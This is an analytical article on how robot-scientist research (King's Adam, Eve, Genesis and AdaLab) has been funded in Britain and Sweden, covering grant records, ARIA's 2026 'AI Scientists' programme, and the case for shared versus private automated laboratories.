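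He told Ohlsson more precisely that Adam brought him 15 minutes of fame and then no funding for five years, after which he got the money to finish Eve. The dates only roughly fit, because Bilsland and colleagues published the results of Eve's screens in 2013, four years after Adam's discoveries. Eve was already doing useful work by then, and somebody was paying for it, although the money could have come from grants awarded before the crisis.

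By 2015, public money was funding AdaLab, a new project on teams of human and robot scientists. The grant record is *Adaptive Automated Scientific Laboratory*, from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which brings together the British research councils. It lists an award of £361,018 from March 2015 to October 2017. After the grant was transferred, a second award of £54,460 ran until June 2018. AdaLab therefore started about two years before the change in mood that King describes.

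The application supports his account in another way. It includes a calculation of the kind a panel worried about the economy might want to see. Drug companies spent about €25 billion a year on research in the European Union. If AdaLab's methods applied to 10% of that work and made it 20% more efficient, the saving would be:

€25 billion × 0.10 × 0.20 = €0.5 billion a year

The applicants called their estimate cautious, but both percentages were assumptions. The 20% was also one of the project's targets, since AdaLab was supposed to discover knowledge at least 20% more efficiently than human scientists working alone. There is no result for this target in the project's record, which refers readers to a duplicate entry for the results. The record lists the 2019 study in which Eve helped improve a model of the diauxic shift. That study compared planned experiments with random ones, not with experiments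 chosen by people, so it could not show whether AdaLab had met the target.

King also complained to Robohub that British applicants once had to write two pages on how their research would make the country richer or healthier. He asked what Alan Turing would have written about the Entscheidungsproblem, the question in mathematical logic that led him to the theory behind modern computers. The example is good but easy to pick with hindsight, because a panel in 1936 would also have seen many impractical proposals that never led to anything.

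Records of successful grants do not show how many applications failed, so they cannot confirm that money was as scarce as King remembers. They do show that some money was available and that at least one successful application made a strongly economic case.

### Who paid for the 2026 system

The funding for the Chalmers system came from both Sweden and Britain. Brunnsåker and colleagues name four funders.

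| Funder | What it is | Grant numbers in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program (WASP) | A Swedish research programme that the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation pays for | None |
| Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) | A British public research council | EP/R022925/2, EP/W004801/1, EP/X032418/1 |
| Chalmers AI Research Centre (CHAIR) | A centre at the university | None |
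| Formas | A Swedish public research council for sustainable development | 2020-01690 |

The paper gives no titles, dates or amounts for these grants and describes the work as only "partially" supported by them, so the funding statement does not show what the system cost.

WASP seems to have been especially important to the group. King told Ohlsson that the programme contacted him in 2019 and funded him to build Genesis. WASP's *The automation of science for the benefit of mankind* says he became a Wallenberg Chair in AI that year and arrived at Chalmers in January 2020. Eve came too, from the University of Manchester. The Chalmers article *Chalmers' Robot Scientist ready for drug discovery* confirms that WASP was paying for Genesis, and the group's Chalmers page, *King Lab*, names WASP as its funder.

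Two of the three EPSRC grants may be for cancer projects, but this is a guess based on the projects' subjects and the people involved. One may be for ACTION on cancer, a plan for software to help doctors choose drug combinations for individual patients. Goldsmiths, University of London's *AI to design cancer treatment drug combinations* reports total funding of £1,378,273 for that project, shared between Goldsmiths, which received £476,570, and the University of Manchester.

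The other is AMBITION, a Cambridge project to give researchers remote access to a laboratory run by AI and robots. According to UKRI's *AMBITION*, the applicants wrote the proposal with the Covid-19 pandemic in mind, after lockdowns had closed laboratories and put years of work at risk. They planned to start with cancer drugs and extend the system to patient care within three to five years.

Even if both guesses are right, adding these sums would not give the cost of the yeast study, because a research grant usually pays for several pieces of work. The papers listed under AMBITION, for example, include one on yeast and two on predicting protein structure or how strongly molecules bind to proteins.

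### Yeast or human cells

King told Robohub that his plan to understand yeast before human cells "doesn't make sense to our funders", who generally want practical work on human cells now. The British grants fit that preference fairly well. AdaLab was meant to produce knowledge about cancer and ageing, ACTION was about cancer treatment, and cancer drugs were chosen as AMBITION's first demonstration.

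But yeast research benefited from at least two of them. The study of the diauxic shift came out of AdaLab, and AMBITION's record lists a later yeast study. According to UKRI's summary of AMBITION's results, the team built a demonstration laboratory for cancer treatment and the biology of eukaryotic cells such as yeast. Funders may have preferred medicine, but they did not stop the researchers from using yeast to pursue medical goals.

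EPSRC (2023) lists King as a member of the team behind "AI for Molecule Making", a proposed British research hub led by the chemist Matthew Gaunt. The bid had passed the outline stage, but this did not guarantee funding.

By contrast, the Swedish Research Council, a public funder, paid for yeast research directly with a grant for 2021 to 2024. Chalmers University of Technology's *Closed-loop inlärning av genome-scale metaboliska modeller med hjälp av "Robot Forskaren" Genesis* (closed-loop learning of genome-scale metabolic models with the help of the robot scientist Genesis) describes the grant. The summary mentions medicine, but the work was to improve a computer model of yeast metabolism.

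The proposal was for Genesis to run 10,000 cycles of experiments in parallel and complete a million experiments during the project. It had 12 culture vessels working by August 2024, in the grant's last year, so it almost certainly fell far short of these targets. The grant may still have paid for useful software and analysis.

WASP recruited King as a professor and paid for a machine to study yeast, which is further evidence that funders do not reject yeast as a general rule. Funding a person rather than a project may give them more freedom, because they do not have to justify each choice of organism to a new panel. King's complaint therefore seems to describe his British grants better than his Swedish ones.

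### Money for autonomous laboratories in 2025 and 2026

The clearest sign of renewed British interest is a programme from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research. ARIA's *AI in Science* describes a call for "AI Scientists" that can plan and run physical experiments. The call attracted 245 applications, more than any earlier ARIA call, and the agency raised the budget from £3 million to £6 million.

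ARIA chose 12 projects, about one for every 20 applications. The budget averages £500,000 per project. King's College London announced that amount for one of them in February, in *AI-powered autonomous lab to optimise sustainable protein production receives £500,000 in funding* (2026). The King's team wants to turn by-products of the food industry into protein.

Each project lasts nine months and has two challenges, one that ARIA expects the system to solve and a harder one that the system will probably struggle with. This design is sensible because the harder challenge should reveal more about where the systems fail. It could also show whether a machine can recover when an experiment goes wrong, which people still had to deal with in the Chalmers study.

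ARIA's nine-month projects are long enough to test a machine, but they are short for some kinds of science and perhaps too short for the machine to transform a field. Each set of growth curves takes 45 hours, so a laboratory could run fewer than 150 consecutive cycles in nine months, which is probably too few to produce a radically better model of the diauxic shift.

Most of the subjects are practical, such as drugs for Alzheimer's disease, better cancer vaccines and materials for displays. In one project, the University of Liverpool aims to improve the reasoning of a mobile robot scientist. Several recipients are private companies, including Lila Sciences, which is developing an "AI NanoScientist", and Edison Scientific, which is working with University College London on how cells age.

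Another project, on "Autonomous Laboratories", has an EPSRC grant and is meant for Britain's national research facilities. The Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC), which runs large shared facilities for scientists, announced the grant in July 2026 in *New AI Project Could Transform How Experimental Science is Done*. The project will use AI to help run experiments and interpret the very large amounts of data they produce. Its leader, Paul Quinn, calls it a "testbed", so it is at an early stage.

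The British government has also started talking to possible suppliers. Scientific Computing World's *UK launches early market engagement for ambitious autonomous lab projects* reports that the government is looking for promising groups that combine robotics, AI and large-scale experiments. Funders usually hold such talks before deciding what to pay for, so they should not be counted as investment yet.

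ARIA's £6 million is more definite because ARIA has chosen the recipients, though the projects may end up spending a different amount than they were awarded. The sum is modest for this kind of work. The whole programme would not pay for one of the largest automated facilities that Fox and Martens describe.

### More hypotheses than experiments

ARIA argues that AI is making hypotheses plentiful, so physically testing them is becoming the bottleneck in science. If the additional hypotheses are weak, though, that would be a reason to choose more carefully which ones to test, not necessarily to buy more robots.

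The Chalmers team tested only seven of its system's 1,933 original hypotheses. At one plate a day, testing the other 1,926 would take more than five years. The results so far suggest that this would be poor value, because the system did no better than chance at predicting whether a compound would help or harm the yeast. Using a few dozen plates to improve its predictions first would cost much less.

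Additional laboratory capacity is most valuable once a system can pick out hypotheses worth testing. Until then, a funder may get more for its money from research on how to choose hypotheses.

### Has the Chalmers result changed funding?

The grants behind the 2026 system came before its results. WASP approached King in 2019, and the Formas grant appears to date from 2020, judging by its number. The new British programmes also came before the Chalmers announcement on 30 September 2026. King's College London announced its ARIA award almost eight months earlier, and STFC announced its project in July.

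ARIA's programme description does not mention the preprint, which funders could have read in 2025. Wik's article lists the study's existing funders and announces no new funding. King says in the article that such systems have "the potential" to make better use of laboratory resources, which is a reasonable hope but not a measured saving.

So far, therefore, funding has influenced the results, and not the other way around. Years of support from WASP and the research councils gave the group the people and equipment to build the system. If the results do affect funding, later awards or policies that cite them will show it.

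The study could still help King's group make a case to funders. It shows that a robot from 2009 can do a new kind of research once it has new software and is connected to other instruments, which would appeal to owners of similar equipment. It is a weaker argument for building many more machines. A careful funder would first want to know the cost of each tested hypothesis, how many hours people worked, and whether the system chose better experiments than a biologist or random selection would.

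### Shared facilities, research grants and private laboratories

The high fixed costs are the best argument for sharing robot scientists. If 20 research groups use one machine, each pays only part of the service contract, and the machine spends less time idle. Smaller universities also get access to equipment they could not afford.

Fox and Martens recommend starting with services that many people need and that staff can standardise, such as preparing samples for DNA sequencing. They suggest a trial in an existing facility, where staff would compare the automated results with those from the usual manual method. Users could then pay a subscription, reserve time or pay for each result. The price would have to cover maintenance, software and staff, because charging only for materials would leave most of the cost unpaid.

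They think specially built self-driving laboratories are the hardest to share. Each usually serves one goal, so its software is difficult to reuse for other projects. Robot time is also hard to divide fairly, because a closed loop may need the robots again as soon as it has a result, while another group is waiting for its turn.

A shared facility could avoid part of this problem. Nearly every test in the Chalmers experiments uses the same eight groups of yeast and the same measurements, even though the hypotheses differ. A facility could therefore offer plates of this kind as a standard service and let each research group use its own software to choose what goes on them. AMBITION's team proposed something similar on a larger scale, a remote laboratory that would run thousands of experiments at once for different groups. So far AMBITION has reported a design and a demonstration, but not a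 national service.

Basic research grants are better for questions that do not fit a standard service. The study of the yeast gene YGR067C, for example, needed 96 wells of cells for each sample. Grants can also pay for work with no obvious customer, such as finding out why lysine protects yeast from concentrated sugar. But they end after a few years, and a robot needs maintenance for as long as it runs. The Swedish Research Council's grant for Genesis ended before the machine was finished.

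Private laboratories can often raise more money and run at a larger scale. Ginkgo Bioworks' robots ran 60 times as many plates in six months as the Chalmers team used in its whole study. A company can also buy a facility that another no longer wants. Arctoris' *Acquisition of Eli Lilly's Automated Laboratory Platform* describes how the British drug-discovery company, which collaborated on AMBITION, bought a remotely controlled laboratory in San Diego and began moving it to Oxford.

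Companies need to expect a return on what they fund. King told Ohlsson that researchers lacked the resources to turn Eve's findings into malaria drugs, and that drug companies had no reason to because the patients are too poor to pay. A company may also have little to gain from publishing failed predictions, which were among the most informative results of the 2026 study.

Public funders could support this kind of research without owning the robots by paying for time in a private laboratory and requiring the scientists to publish everything, including the failures. Fox and Martens note that renting turns a large purchase into a regular fee and leaves the provider to deal with outdated equipment. A team that ran the Chalmers experiments this way would also have an invoice, so it could finally report what each tested hypothesis cost, and another laboratory could compare that with the cost of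 doing the same work by hand.
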